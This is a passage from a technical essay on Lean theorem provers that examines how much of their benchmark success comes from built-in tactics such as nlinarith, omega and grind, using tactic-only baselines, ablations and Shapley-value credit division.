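| `hd.le.trans hdc` | Proves again that c is not negative, from 0 ≤ d ≤ c | The policy, using two library facts |
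| `pow_three` applied to a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a | Gives hints to nlinarith | The policy |
| Products and multipliers | Finish the proof | nlinarith |

The five calls to linarith are a convenience, since the policy could write out such a step itself. In the fourth row, it proves 0 ≤ c both with linarith and without it, within two lines.

The inequality of means is the main idea. Once the policy has used it, it is enough to prove that

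(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1.

Human solutions commonly start the same way, and they have been public since 2020, so the policy may owe this step to its pretraining.

Nlinarith then has to multiply the bound on aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ by a + 2b + 3c + 4d. It only multiplies facts it already has, but this is enough because

a + 2b + 3c + 4d = (a − b) + 3(b − c) + 6(c − d) + 10d,

and the hypotheses say that none of the four parts on the right is negative. Nlinarith can multiply the bound by each part separately and leave linarith to find the multipliers 1, 3, 6 and 10.

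The four remaining hints use the lemma `pow_three`, probably to make nlinarith add facts such as (a − b)² ≥ 0, which it can multiply by others, such as d > 0. The lemma says only that x³ = x·(x·x), which is true of every number and so gives linarith no new information. But nlinarith looks for squares in its hints too, and the hint for a − b contains (a − b)·(a − b). A person would normally supply the square directly, with `sq_nonneg (a - b)`.

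### A plan that ends in one call

The policy has to do more in the same collection's proof of a 2018 Putnam problem. The problem is about a smooth function f from the plane to itself whose four partial derivatives are all positive and satisfy a further inequality. The task is to prove that f never sends two different points to the same point.

AlphaProof's proof assumes that f takes the same value at two different points and follows f along the line between them. It projects the values of f onto the direction of that line and makes the claim that the result always increases, which would make the values at the two ends different. The proof introduces these claims one after another with `suffices`, a tactic that replaces the goal with a claim that implies it. The rest is a calculation with derivatives.

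Let u and v be the horizontal and vertical distances between the points. Let p and q be the derivative of f's first component in the horizontal direction and of its second component in the vertical direction, and let s be the sum of the other two derivatives. AlphaProof has to show that pu² + suv + qv² > 0, given that q > 0 and pq > s²/4. It deals with u = 0 separately. For the main case, it calls nlinarith with two hints, one of which contains the square of 2qv + su. The other says that u² > 0. They work because

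4q(pu² + suv + qv²) = (2qv + su)² + 4(pq − s²/4)u².

The first term on the right is at least 0 and the second is positive, so the left side is positive. This is completing the square, as taught in school. Nlinarith can check the identity and multiply the necessary facts together, but it cannot produce the expression 2qv + su. The policy supplied that expression, along with the line, the projection and the separate case. Just before calling nlinarith, the policy also replaced the derivative with a single letter, which made the expressions simpler.

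### Failed calls to automation

Failed proofs give a less flattering picture. Yu and colleagues took 100 failed proofs from each of five provers on FormalMATH, their benchmark of 5,560 problems. A language model, o4-mini, made a first classification of the errors, which human experts then corrected. One proof could have several errors, so the rows do not add up to 100%:

| Prover | Misused automation | Incomplete proof | Redundant hypothesis | Failure on a hard inequality |
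|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | 62% | 77% | 18% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 65% | 62% | 34% | 13% |
| Goedel-Prover | 78% | 86% | 27% | 20% |
| STP | 74% | 44% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimina-Prover | 43% | 93% | 36% | 20% |

The share of failed proofs with misused automation ranges from 43% to 78%. The first two rows describe the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and the small rise from 62% to 65% is not evidence that reinforcement learning made the problem worse. All five provers date from 2024 or early 2025, so later ones may fail differently. Yu and colleagues did not classify successful proofs this way, and those may call automation just as often.

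Their examples also suggest that the prover often makes its mistake before it calls a tactic. In one, it has to name a number a with certain properties. It chooses 0, which does not have them, and then calls `simp`, which cannot prove the resulting false statement. A missing pair of brackets also makes the theorem itself false as printed, because it lets a = −1 satisfy one side of an equivalence for every function.

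Another example asks for a proof that, for positive a, b and c,

1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc).

The prover tried to clear the denominators and then called nlinarith with the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a. Multiplying the three denominators together gives a polynomial of degree 9 with up to 55 terms, which is too much for nlinarith. Yu and colleagues suggest showing that each fraction is at most 1/(abc), but this only bounds the sum by 3/(abc). The usual proof starts with a³ + b³ ≥ ab(a + b), from which it follows that

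1/(a³ + b³ + abc) ≤ c/(abc(a + b + c)).

The bounds for the other two fractions have a and b in the numerator instead of c, so the three bounds add up to 1/(abc). Nlinarith can prove a³ + b³ ≥ ab(a + b) from the hint (a − b)² ≥ 0, which it multiplies by a > 0 and b > 0. The prover used the right tactic and hints, but on the whole problem rather than on one fraction at a time.

The third task is to prove that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions. One attempt uses remainders on division by 13. Cubes leave only 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, and fourth powers only 0, 1, 3 or 9. None of the 20 combinations adds up to a number with remainder 7, and omega closes them all. Another attempt, which followed a solution written in ordinary English, uses 7 instead of 13 and fails. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to not giving omega enough detail. But division by 7 can't give a contradiction however much detail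 the prover adds, because both sides of the equation leave remainder 0 when x and y are multiples of 7. The successful attempt depended on choosing 13, though a prover could also find that number by trying small primes in turn.

### Intermediate claims in AI-written libraries

If provers often succeed by cutting problems up, their proofs should contain many intermediate claims. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, counted how often proofs state such a claim with `have` or `suffices`. They compared three libraries in which people review every contribution with four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line review:

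| Library | Written by | Intermediate claims per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 |

AI-written proofs are also longer, but length does not explain the whole gap. Proofs in the AI-written libraries introduce 12 to 21 new facts per hundred tactic steps, compared with 6 to 8 in the human-written libraries.

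A library's purpose may explain part of the difference. Mathlib keeps an archive of one-off proofs and counterexamples outside the main library. People write and review these too, but the archive has 0.89 claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. Someone who wants to prove a single result has less reason to turn each intermediate fact into a separate lemma that others can reuse. Asher and Pellegrino also point out that Mathlib's contributors have been reorganising it for years, while the other libraries are young.

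The count of intermediate claims is a poor guide to how much thought each one contains, because a one-line `have` that prepares a fact for `linarith` counts as much as the main idea of a proof. A proof with a low count can still depend on automation, since `by simp` contains no intermediate claims.

Human proofs rely on automation too. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that the mix of tactics varies between areas of the library and reflects the methods each field prefers. A prover trained on Mathlib may therefore pick up different habits for, say, algebra and topology. Lean also fills in much of every proof without a visible tactic call, so a prover gets this help even if it never calls simp. Li and colleagues found that 74.2% of the links between Mathlib's definitions and theorems do not appear in the source code, because Lean adds them automatically.

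### Relying on tactics or preparing work for them

All this supports two explanations of a trained prover's success. The prover may rely on its tactics and mostly learn which of them to try, or its main skill may be breaking a problem into pieces that the tactics can finish.

Success rates by subject seem to suggest that provers rely on tactics. With its largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 72.6% of the algebra problems and 75.7% of the number theory problems in a benchmark of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Tactics such as nlinarith and omega are most useful in algebra and number theory, and no comparable tactic exists for a typical counting argument. But combinatorics problems may be harder for a prover whatever tactics it has.

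Training data could also explain such gaps. On FormalMATH, Goedel-Prover solved 17.47% of the high-school algebra problems and none of the discrete mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its training data, because algebra and applied mathematics made up 68% of a sample of 200 training problems. Precalculus fits this explanation less well. Goedel-Prover solved 33.71% of the precalculus problems, though precalculus, discrete mathematics and number theory together made up less than 5% of the sample. Precalculus problems often involve rearranging formulas, which tactics do well.

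The individual proofs better support the view that provers prepare work for the tactics. Linarith and nlinarith would never have introduced the line between two points in the Putnam problem, and omega would not have supplied the division by 13. The failed inequality shows what happens when a prover has a suitable tactic but doesn't break the problem into parts. However, the published AlphaProof proofs are a few successes that its developers selected, so they show what the policy can do but not how often it does it. In NanoProof's 30-step proof, by contrast, nearly all the steps the policy added were unnecessary.

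Neither reading settles where a prover learned to divide problems as it does. Completing the square and taking remainders are standard textbook methods. AlphaProof is more likely to have discovered the stranger parts of its proofs itself. It gives variables names such as `and`, which a Mathlib reviewer would be unlikely to accept, and it passes squares to nlinarith inside identities that are true of every number. In the Putnam proof, for example, the hint for 2qv + su is just the identity x² = x·x. Few people would write hints in this form, so AlphaProof probably learned it through trial and error. If so, part of what it discovered was how to use nlinarith, rather than anything about inequalities.

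## How many problems the tactics solve alone

The simplest way to find out how much of a prover's score its tactics could earn is to run the tactics without the prover. A researcher takes a fixed list of tactics and tries each one on every problem in a benchmark, with no hints. In Lean, the whole experiment can fit into one proof that stays the same for every problem:

```lean
first
  | (simp; done)
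  | (norm_num; done)
  | omega
  | linarith
  | nlinarith
  | grind
```

Lean tries the alternatives in order and keeps the first that works. The command `done` fails if any goal remains, so a problem doesn't count as solved if `simp` only simplifies the statement. The share of problems solved this way is called the tactic-only baseline. It depends on the list of tactics, the time each one gets, and the version of Lean and Mathlib.

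### Competition problems

The 244 test problems of miniF2F include 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 60 from two American school contests, and most of the rest come from mathematics courses. In *miniF2F-Dafny*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) ran grind alone on all 244, and it solved 79 (32.4%).

They also translated the benchmark into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that passes statements to the SMT solver Z3. Dafny users normally help the verifier by writing intermediate claims, but Bakšys and colleagues left every proof empty and allowed 30 seconds and four tries per problem. Dafny proved 95 problems (38.9%). It had 67 solved problems in common with grind, while Dafny alone solved 28 and grind alone solved 12. Together they solved 107 problems, or 44% of the benchmark, without a trained model.

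One of Dafny's successes is a 1959 Olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never have a common factor greater than 1. A person might notice that 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1. The trained prover Seed-Prover wrote a Lean proof of about 20 lines, most of which rearrange the two expressions.

Dafny's result calls for some caution because its mathematics relies on axioms. Bakšys and colleagues wrote a file of 81 definitions that states the properties of logarithms, sums and so on without constructing them, and an axiom that assumes too much could make a problem too easy. To test this, they deleted the file and reran the 201 problems Dafny had solved in the test and validation sets. Dafny still solved 142. The other 59 mention notions such as powers and greatest common divisors, which the file supplies.

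Trained provers score far higher than either baseline. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, compare their own prover with the published results of others:

| Prover | 32 attempts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192 attempts) |
| Kimina-Prover-70B | 84.0% | 92.2% (with reinforcement learning at test time) |
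| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) |

Pythagoras-Prover's score of 93.0% means that it solved 227 problems and missed 17. Since grind solved 79, and at most 17 of those can be ones that Pythagoras-Prover missed, the two have between 62 and 79 solved problems in common. grind alone therefore solves between 27% and 35% of the problems that Pythagoras-Prover solves, assuming that both evaluations used the same problems.

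That assumption is only roughly right, because Leang and colleagues used a revised version of miniF2F with several faulty statements corrected. They also ran their tests on Lean 4.9, and grind arrived with Lean 4.22, so Pythagoras-Prover cannot have called grind on any of these problems and must have solved them with older tactics or with steps of its own. The 79 problems are easy for today's automation, but we can't infer from that how the prover solved them. A longer list of tactics would also raise the baseline. For example, grind is weak on inequalities that involve products, so adding nlinarith would probably help.

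The Dafny experiment also shows that a model's score can include problems the verifier solves alone. Bakšys and colleagues asked eight language models to supply hints where the empty proof had failed, and counted the 95 problems that needed no hints towards every model's total. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.7%, or 153 problems, of which 58 needed its hints. GPT-OSS 20B scored 43.4%, or 106 problems, of which 11 needed its hints.

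### Unfinished proofs from real projects

Lean users write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not finished. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected these placeholders from 78 public projects and tested several approaches on 1,000 recent ones. More than half came from projects to formalise a particular theorem or theory, and 216 came from teaching materials. The tactics tested included `ring`, `linarith`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `aesop`, `grind` and `exact?`, which searches the library for a theorem that proves the goal outright.

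| Approach | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| List of tactics | 8.4% | |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini Pro 3 | 11.0% | 20.5% |

The best result, 30.3%, came from an agent built on Gemini Flash 3, which could search the library and revise its proof up to 16 times in response to Lean's error messages.

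Kimina-Prover solved fewer tasks in 32 attempts than the tactics did in a single pass, and Goedel-Prover-V2 needed many attempts to overtake them. The provers had disadvantages that the tactics don't, so these results don't show that they are less capable than the tactics they call. Letson and colleagues point out that both provers trained on older versions of Lean, so a sound proof may fail because a lemma has since been renamed. Both also trained mainly on competition problems and on proving whole theorems, whereas a `sorry` is often a gap in the middle of someone else's argument. The tactics come with each project's own version of Lean and work directly on the goal at the gap.

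In one failed attempt, Goedel-Prover-V2 had to prove that if a random path is right-continuous with left limits, then so is its squared norm. The prover broke the task into smaller claims, then wrote `sorry` for nearly all of them. One of these claims was that the norm is continuous, which is already a lemma in Mathlib.

The 8.4% probably understates what tactics can do in ordinary work. People tend to leave a `sorry` where the obvious tactics have failed, so the easiest goals never enter the collection. Some of the tasks may also be false, and nobody knows how many. The tactics solved 84 (24%) of the 357 tasks that at least one approach solved.

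A good part of this came from looking up existing theorems. Among the tactics, `exact?` solved the most tasks that no other tactic could, mainly exercises in teaching projects whose answer is a single Mathlib theorem. Someone had already proved the theorem, and the tactic only had to find it. `grind` came second by this measure, and its successes were spread over a wider range of projects. The tactics also solved some tasks that none of the language models or agents could, so even the strongest approach would have solved more tasks if it had tried the tactics first.

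### Small steps from a textbook

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how tactics do on problems that a person has already broken into pieces, which is useful to know if breaking problems up is a prover's main skill. It starts from the published solutions to 3,015 exercises in Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis*, a standard calculus collection. Each line of reasoning becomes one or more small theorems, for a total of 26,116 steps. Each step has the solution's earlier conclusions among its hypotheses, so proving it doesn't require finding them.

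They then tried eight tactics on every step:

| Tactic | Steps solved |
|---|---|
| `aesop` | 9.67% |
| `nlinarith` | 2.85% |
| `linarith` | 2.75% |
| `norm_num` | 2.45% |
| `simp` | 1.88% |
| `assumption` | 1.78% |
| `ring` | 1.08% |
| `omega` | 0.17% |
| At least one of the eight | 11.20% |

Aesop probably solves more steps than simp because it uses the hypotheses. An average step has more than eight, and plain simp ignores them all, whereas aesop runs a version of simp that uses them. The other seven tactics together add only about 400 steps to the 2,500 that aesop solves. The list omits grind and `exact?`, which along with aesop were the most successful tactics on SorryDB, so adding them would probably raise the share solved above 11.20%.

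Automation designed for calculus did no better. Xie and colleagues also wrote the steps in their own small proof language, which has built-in solvers for derivatives, limits and integrals. These solvers alone closed 10.87% of the steps. An agent using the language model GPT-5.6-sol then worked on the remaining steps and closed another 4,889. Of all the steps closed, the solvers account for 37% and the agent for 63%.

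The eight Lean tactics leave 23,191 steps that none of them can prove. With eight attempts at each, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 6,374 of these (27.48%), so its score clearly does not come only from problems that a single tactic can finish. The published figures also make it possible to work out how its successes divide:

```
solved among all steps:         35.39% of 26,116   ≈ 9,242
solved where the tactics fail:                       6,374
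solved where a tactic works:    9,242 - 6,374      ≈ 2,868
share of all its successes:     2,868 / 9,242      ≈ 31%
```

The percentages give the same answer without the published count. The steps that no tactic solves make up 88.80% of the benchmark, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proves 27.48% of them, which is 24.40% of the benchmark. The other 10.99 of its 35.39 percentage points, again 31% of its total, come from steps that a tactic can prove. The count of 2,868 is below the 2,925 steps that the tactics solve, as it must be, so the prover solves about 98% of those steps.

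The same calculation for the other two provers in the study, and for a single attempt, gives these shares:

| Prover | Share within the tactics' reach, one attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 38% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39% | 33% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 41% | 35% |

The share falls because extra attempts mostly help with the harder steps. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proves about 2,300 more steps with eight attempts than with one, and the tactics cannot prove about nine-tenths of these additional steps.

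The 31% measures only how many of the prover's successes were possible without training a prover. The share of its success that it owes to the tactics could be lower, because it may have written out a longer argument for a step that aesop would have finished at once. It could also be higher, because its proofs of the steps the tactics can't finish alone may be full of calls to nlinarith and simp.

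The tactics alone probably solve a much smaller share of what the strongest general-purpose models prove. On a sample of 280 steps, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 87.86% with eight attempts, while none of the three specialised provers reached 40%. If the tactics solve about 11% of this sample too, they solve about an eighth of what each of those two models proves. This is a rough guess, because Xie and colleagues chose equal numbers of steps from each topic and each range of proof lengths, so the sample does not mirror the whole benchmark.

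Models that can prove single steps often fail on whole exercises. The same two models solved 21.43% and 13.93% of the complete exercises from which the 280 steps came, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved only 4.28% of all 3,015. On a whole exercise, the prover has to find the intermediate conclusions as well as prove them. These results fit the view that much of the difficulty is in dividing a problem into steps, though a long proof also offers more chances for an ordinary error.

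### Using aesop to discard easy problems

Some researchers remove the statements a tactic can prove before they publish a benchmark, so that easy statements don't inflate anyone's score. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose facts that mathematicians take for granted but that Mathlib may lack. They removed 289 statements as trivial because aesop proved them immediately, which left 4,028. An earlier project, LeanConjecturer, also used aesop to filter statements proposed by a language model.

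The share of trivial statements was 4.1% in basic subjects such as real analysis, 6.6% in applied ones such as advanced probability, and 10.8% in abstract ones such as category theory. The last figure may be high partly because Mathlib's authors have long prepared their category theory for aesop.

Scores on filtered and unfiltered benchmarks are hard to compare. The best single model, GPT-5.1 with a low reasoning setting, proved 19.39% of the statements left after filtering, and all seven models together proved 37.39%. If the 289 trivial statements had stayed in and GPT-5.1 had proved them all, its score would have been about 25%.

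The filter also catches only statements that its tactic can prove. If aesop fails on a statement, grind or nlinarith may still prove it, or `exact?` may find a theorem that it restates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some restatements of existing Mathlib facts may remain.

### Problems that are one step away

A tactic-only baseline counts a problem as unsolved even if the right hint, or a single step beforehand, would let a tactic finish it. For example, nlinarith fails on the earlier inequality x² + y² ≥ 2xy by itself but proves it when given the square of x − y as a hint. Similarly, aesop proved far more of Limperg and From's lemmas about lists once they had set up the inductions by hand.

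Such a hint can be very slight. One contest problem in miniF2F asks for a proof that pq − (p + q) is never 194 when p and q are primes between 4 and 18. If it were 194, then (p − 1)(q − 1) would be 195, which is odd, but p − 1 and q − 1 are both even. The language model Qwen3 Coder 30B got Dafny to prove this by stating six facts, that 195 is odd and that each of the possible values of p − 1 (4, 6, 10, 12 and 16) is even. Dafny can check each of these facts by itself, but the model had to state them before Dafny found the proof. It is hard to tell whether the model worked out the whole argument or just gave the solver a helpful hint, especially since Bakšys and colleagues found that reordering the claims in a proof can make Dafny fail.

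Other hints contain most of the mathematics. An Olympiad problem from 1964 states that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the fact that twice the difference between the two sides of the inequality is

(a − b)²(a + b − c) + (b − c)²(b + c − a) + (c − a)²(c + a − b).

None of these terms can be negative, because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. A tactic-only baseline counts both this problem and the one about primes as failures, although this one needed an identity that few people would find quickly and the one about primes needed a list of even numbers.

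*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) tests automation on Mathlib's own theorems. For each theorem, every tool received the theorems that the original human proof had used directly, and had 10 seconds to find a proof. The tools included aesop, grind, `simp_all`, Duper, which is a general-purpose search program written in Lean, and a new tactic that calls Vampire, an external prover in the resolution tradition. Together they proved 124,854 theorems, and they would have proved about 103,700 without the new tactic. A trained prover would have to find the relevant lemmas in the library before it could get the same help from grind.

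## How to test a prover by removing tactics

A tactic-only baseline runs the tactics on their own, while a tactic ablation tests the prover with some of its tactics removed. The ablation's result depends heavily on whether the tactics are removed before or after training.

### Training and testing with and without tactics

A researcher can withhold the tactics in training, in testing, in both or in neither, and measure the solve rate in each case. The percentages below are invented to show how to read such a result.

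| Invented figures | Tested with the tactics | Tested without them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the tactics | 60% | 20% |
| Trained without them | 50% | 45% |

Removing the tactics only for the test lowers the prover's score by 40 points, or two-thirds. This drop overstates how much the tactics contribute, because the prover spent its whole training finishing goals with calls such as `linarith` and keeps writing them after Lean starts to reject them. Some of the resulting failures are on goals that it could have learned to prove another way if it had been trained without the tactics.

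The figure of 45% comes from a second prover with the same network, problems and amount of training, which never had the tactics at all. Comparing the two separates habit from need:

```
lost by removing the tactics only at the test:   60 - 20 = 40 points
recovered by retraining without them:            45 - 20 = 25 points
still missing after retraining:                  60 - 45 = 15 points
```

The size of the habit also depends on the type of prover. If a prover writes whole proofs, one forbidden call makes the entire proof fail, whereas a step-by-step prover loses only that suggestion and can try the next one on its list. A researcher can help both kinds by blocking the forbidden names during generation, but the network may still write poor substitutes because it had little practice with the alternatives in training.

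The remaining figure, 50%, is for a prover trained without the tactics but given them for the test. It would not call them by itself, so a program has to try them on every goal, and should do the same for the prover that scored 60%. In this example, having the tactics adds 5 points, and training with them adds another 10. Those 10 points might come from skills that are useful only with the tactics, such as choosing good hints for nlinarith.

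The 45% is not purely discovered skill, since the second prover still has Mathlib's lemmas and its pretraining.

Machine-learning researchers faced a similar problem in testing which parts of an image a network relies on. If blanking out some pixels lowers the network's accuracy, those pixels may have carried useful information, or the network may not have been trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the same pixels from the training images and trained new networks, five times for each setting. Accuracy then fell much less than it did without retraining. They also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information. When they removed the useless features first, the retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone, while the accuracy of models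 without retraining fell early.

The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers have used retraining only at small scale because it is expensive. Few could afford to repeat AlphaProof's million training updates. NanoProof would be more realistic to test, since it is much smaller and its code and data are public.

Repeated training runs would also show how much of a difference in scores is due to chance. On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a gap of one percentage point is only two or three problems, which a lucky run could easily produce, while a gap of 15 points is about 37 problems.

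### When one tactic can replace another

A researcher who wants to know which tactics matter might remove them one at a time. This can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that a prover's only automation tactics are omega and grind, and that the researcher trains and tests a separate prover for each combination:

| Tactics available | Solve rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| omega and grind | 60% |
| grind only | 59% |
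| omega only | 58% |
| Neither | 45% |

Removing omega lowers the prover's score by 1 point and removing grind lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 15. Each tactic can do most of the integer arithmetic that the other would have done, so removing only one makes it seem unimportant.

*Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem with collections of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. If a collection contains two copies of an excellent solver, removing either copy changes nothing, so both appear worthless. Something close to this happened in one category of a 2014 solver competition, where Riss and Riss.1 each solved 172 of the 300 problems, but neither added anything to a collection of all the other solvers.

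Testing each tactic alone, by contrast, overstates their combined effect. In the invented example, omega adds 13 points to a prover with no automation and grind adds 14. These gains sum to 27 points, but adding both tactics gains only 15. The sum is too high because it double-counts the problems that both tactics can handle.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids both errors by averaging over every order in which one could add the tactics:

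```
                     omega adds       grind adds
omega first          58 - 45 = 13     60 - 58 = 2
grind first          60 - 59 = 1      59 - 45 = 14
average              7                8
```

The shares of 7 and 8 add up to the full 15 points. As Fréchette and colleagues explain, the Shapley value is the only measure with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, a component that never makes a difference gets nothing, interchangeable components get equal shares, and a component's share of two scores added together is the sum of its shares of each score.

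Shapley values also handle tactics that only help when used together. Suppose instead that the prover solves 45% of problems with neither tactic or just one, and 60% with both. Removing either tactic lowers the score by 15 points, and adding those two drops would suggest a combined value of 30 points. The Shapley values divide the actual 15-point gain equally, giving each tactic 7.5 points.

The same calculation works with real figures from the miniF2F results of Bakšys and colleagues. Dafny alone solved 95 problems, grind alone solved 79, and together they solved 107. Dafny adds 95 problems if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 61.5. Grind adds 79 or 12, for a share of 45.5. This splits the credit equally for each of the 67 problems that both solved.

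Dividing credit in this way can change a ranking considerably. In the 2014 competition, the solver SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value in its category, though two others solved more problems and every problem it solved was also solved by at least one other solver. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (Dang, 2022) shows how a weak solver can complement a strong one. Yuck came second to last in a 2021 contest for solvers of scheduling and similar puzzles, but adding it to the winner raised the score from 50% to 62% of what all the entrants could achieve together, more than adding any other entrant did.

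Analyzing a collection of solvers requires running each solver only once, because the collection succeeds whenever one of its members does. But a prover can use several tactics in one proof, so every combination needs its own test and, to rule out habits learned with the removed tactics, its own training run. Six tactics have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Running 64 tests may be practical, but training 64 provers usually is not. Grouping tactics that do similar work, such as omega, lia and grind, and removing a whole group at a time reduces the number of runs.

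### How a removed tactic can leak back

Even a well-planned ablation may fail to remove a tactic's strategy, most obviously because other tactics can still apply it. For example, aesop runs simp, and grind has its own integer solver. A researcher could disable simp's code itself, but this would break many tactics that the experiment was meant to keep.

Library lemmas can supply the missing step too. Without nlinarith, a prover can still prove x² + y² ≥ 2xy in one line, because Mathlib contains the inequality:

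```lean
example (x y : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 ≥ 2 * x * y :=
  two_mul_le_add_sq x y
```

The prover has to find the lemma, but it doesn't have to find the idea of squaring x − y, because the person who proved the lemma for the library already did. Restricting the prover to a list of permitted lemmas stops it from relying on such lemmas, but someone has to decide which ones contain too much of the answer.

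Lean also lets users define macros, new commands that stand for a series of existing ones. If an imported file defines a command `arith` that calls `omega`, a program that searches the prover's text for "omega" will miss the call. Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, forbid additional imports in their tests partly because an import can hide a changed definition. A macro can also rebuild part of a forbidden tactic from permitted steps, for example by repeating `rw` with a list of simplifying lemmas. If the prover worked out such a macro for itself, the macro would be closer to a discovered skill than to a leak.

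A tactic's influence is hardest to remove from the training data. A prover that trains without simp should not learn from Mathlib proofs that call it. Deleting those proofs would also remove many examples of reasoning unrelated to simp, so the prover might do worse because it has fewer examples. Replacing each call with the rewrites that simp performed would keep the proofs, but it would show the prover which lemmas people had selected for simp and in which direction to use them. Removing the influence of pretraining would require training a new network from scratch on filtered text.

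Researchers can catch some leaks by searching the finished proof. The proof terms that omega builds normally cite helper theorems whose names begin with `Lean.Omega`. The search should cover only the new proof, since the library lemmas it uses may also have proofs by omega. Simp is harder to detect this way because it relies largely on general facts about equality, which also appear in handwritten proofs.

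### Matching the computing budget

Removing a tactic such as nlinarith shifts work from Lean to the network, which has to write out more of the argument itself. Giving the provers with and without nlinarith 32 attempts each per problem ignores the time the tactic spends searching. Giving them five minutes each counts that time, so a slow tactic leaves the prover less time for other work.

*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* set a strict limit of 10 seconds for each tool, including the time to extract the lemmas and check the proof in the kernel. The experiment also switched off Lean's own limit on computation, which might have stopped some attempts before the 10 seconds were up. The limit for a trained prover should likewise include the time the network takes to generate its text.

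The connection between prover and proof assistant also has to stay the same. Viennot and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 up to 300 seconds for each miniF2F problem in Rocq. It solved 50% of the problems when it could only compile whole files, and 80% with a server that kept the proof open between steps and offered several other tools. If an ablation also slowed communication with the proof assistant, the resulting drop in solved problems could be mistaken for the effect of losing a tactic.

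Matching training budgets fairly is harder. A prover without automation solves fewer problems at first, so it has fewer successful proofs to learn from, even if it gets the same number of updates. The invented score of 45% might therefore rise with longer training, so it would help to report the gap at several budgets. If the gap shrank from 15 points to 5 as training continued, the tactics would mostly be saving time, but if it stayed at 15, they would probably be doing something the prover cannot easily learn.

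Extra attempts can also make a learned component look better than it is. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) reports a simple control for this. The experiment ran aesop after each of the eight best opening tactics suggested by ReProver, a trained prover. The control used eight suggestions that ReProver had made for a different theorem. On theorems that depend on the axiom of choice, the proper suggestions led to nine proofs and the swapped ones to none. Nine is a small number, but the difference suggests that ReProver's choices mattered, not just the extra attempts. An ablation could use the same control to check whether a prover's hints fit the problem.

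### Proof length as a second measure

Removing tactics does not change a prover's solve rate if the prover still reaches a proof by a longer route. Researchers can detect the longer proofs by comparing proof lengths with and without the tactics, on problems the prover solves both ways.

*When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) gives two proofs of a miniF2F problem, which states that if n leaves remainder 5 on division by 7, then 5n leaves remainder 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved it with the single tactic `omega`. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B wrote nine intermediate claims and finished with `simp` and `norm_num`. Banning `omega` would not affect Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's proof, which doesn't use it.

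Of the nine claims in the longer proof, four repeat the goal and four repeat the hypothesis. The only new claim is the ninth, that 5n leaves the same remainder as 5 times the remainder of n. The prover then only has to calculate that 25 leaves remainder 4.

A length comparison should therefore use proofs with the unnecessary steps removed. Kripner and Straka's program for this starts again after every deletion, because removing one step can make another unnecessary. Even then, length can only supplement the solve rate. The comparison covers only problems that the prover solves both with and without the tactics. These tend to be the easier ones, and they exclude the problems most affected by the removal, which the prover can no longer solve.

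### Meno

*Ablation and the Meno* (Fan and DeDeo, April 2026) presents a system that withholds chosen tactics inside Lean. Its agent, Meno, usually runs on the language models Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6. Meno plans a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, writes a Lean outline with gaps and tries to fill them, returning to an earlier stage when it gets stuck. It learns from Lean's responses which tactics are missing. Each proof cost between 50 cents and $3.

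Fan and DeDeo sort tactics in three ways so that an experiment can remove a meaningful group. The first is by level:

| Level | What the tactics do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take single steps or control the order of others | `exact`, `apply`, `cases`, `repeat` |
| 1 | Organise the proof | `have`, `suffices`, `rw` |
| 2 | Put expressions in a standard form | `simp`, `ring`, `norm_num` |
| 3 | Run a solver or a search | `omega`, `linarith`, `grind` |
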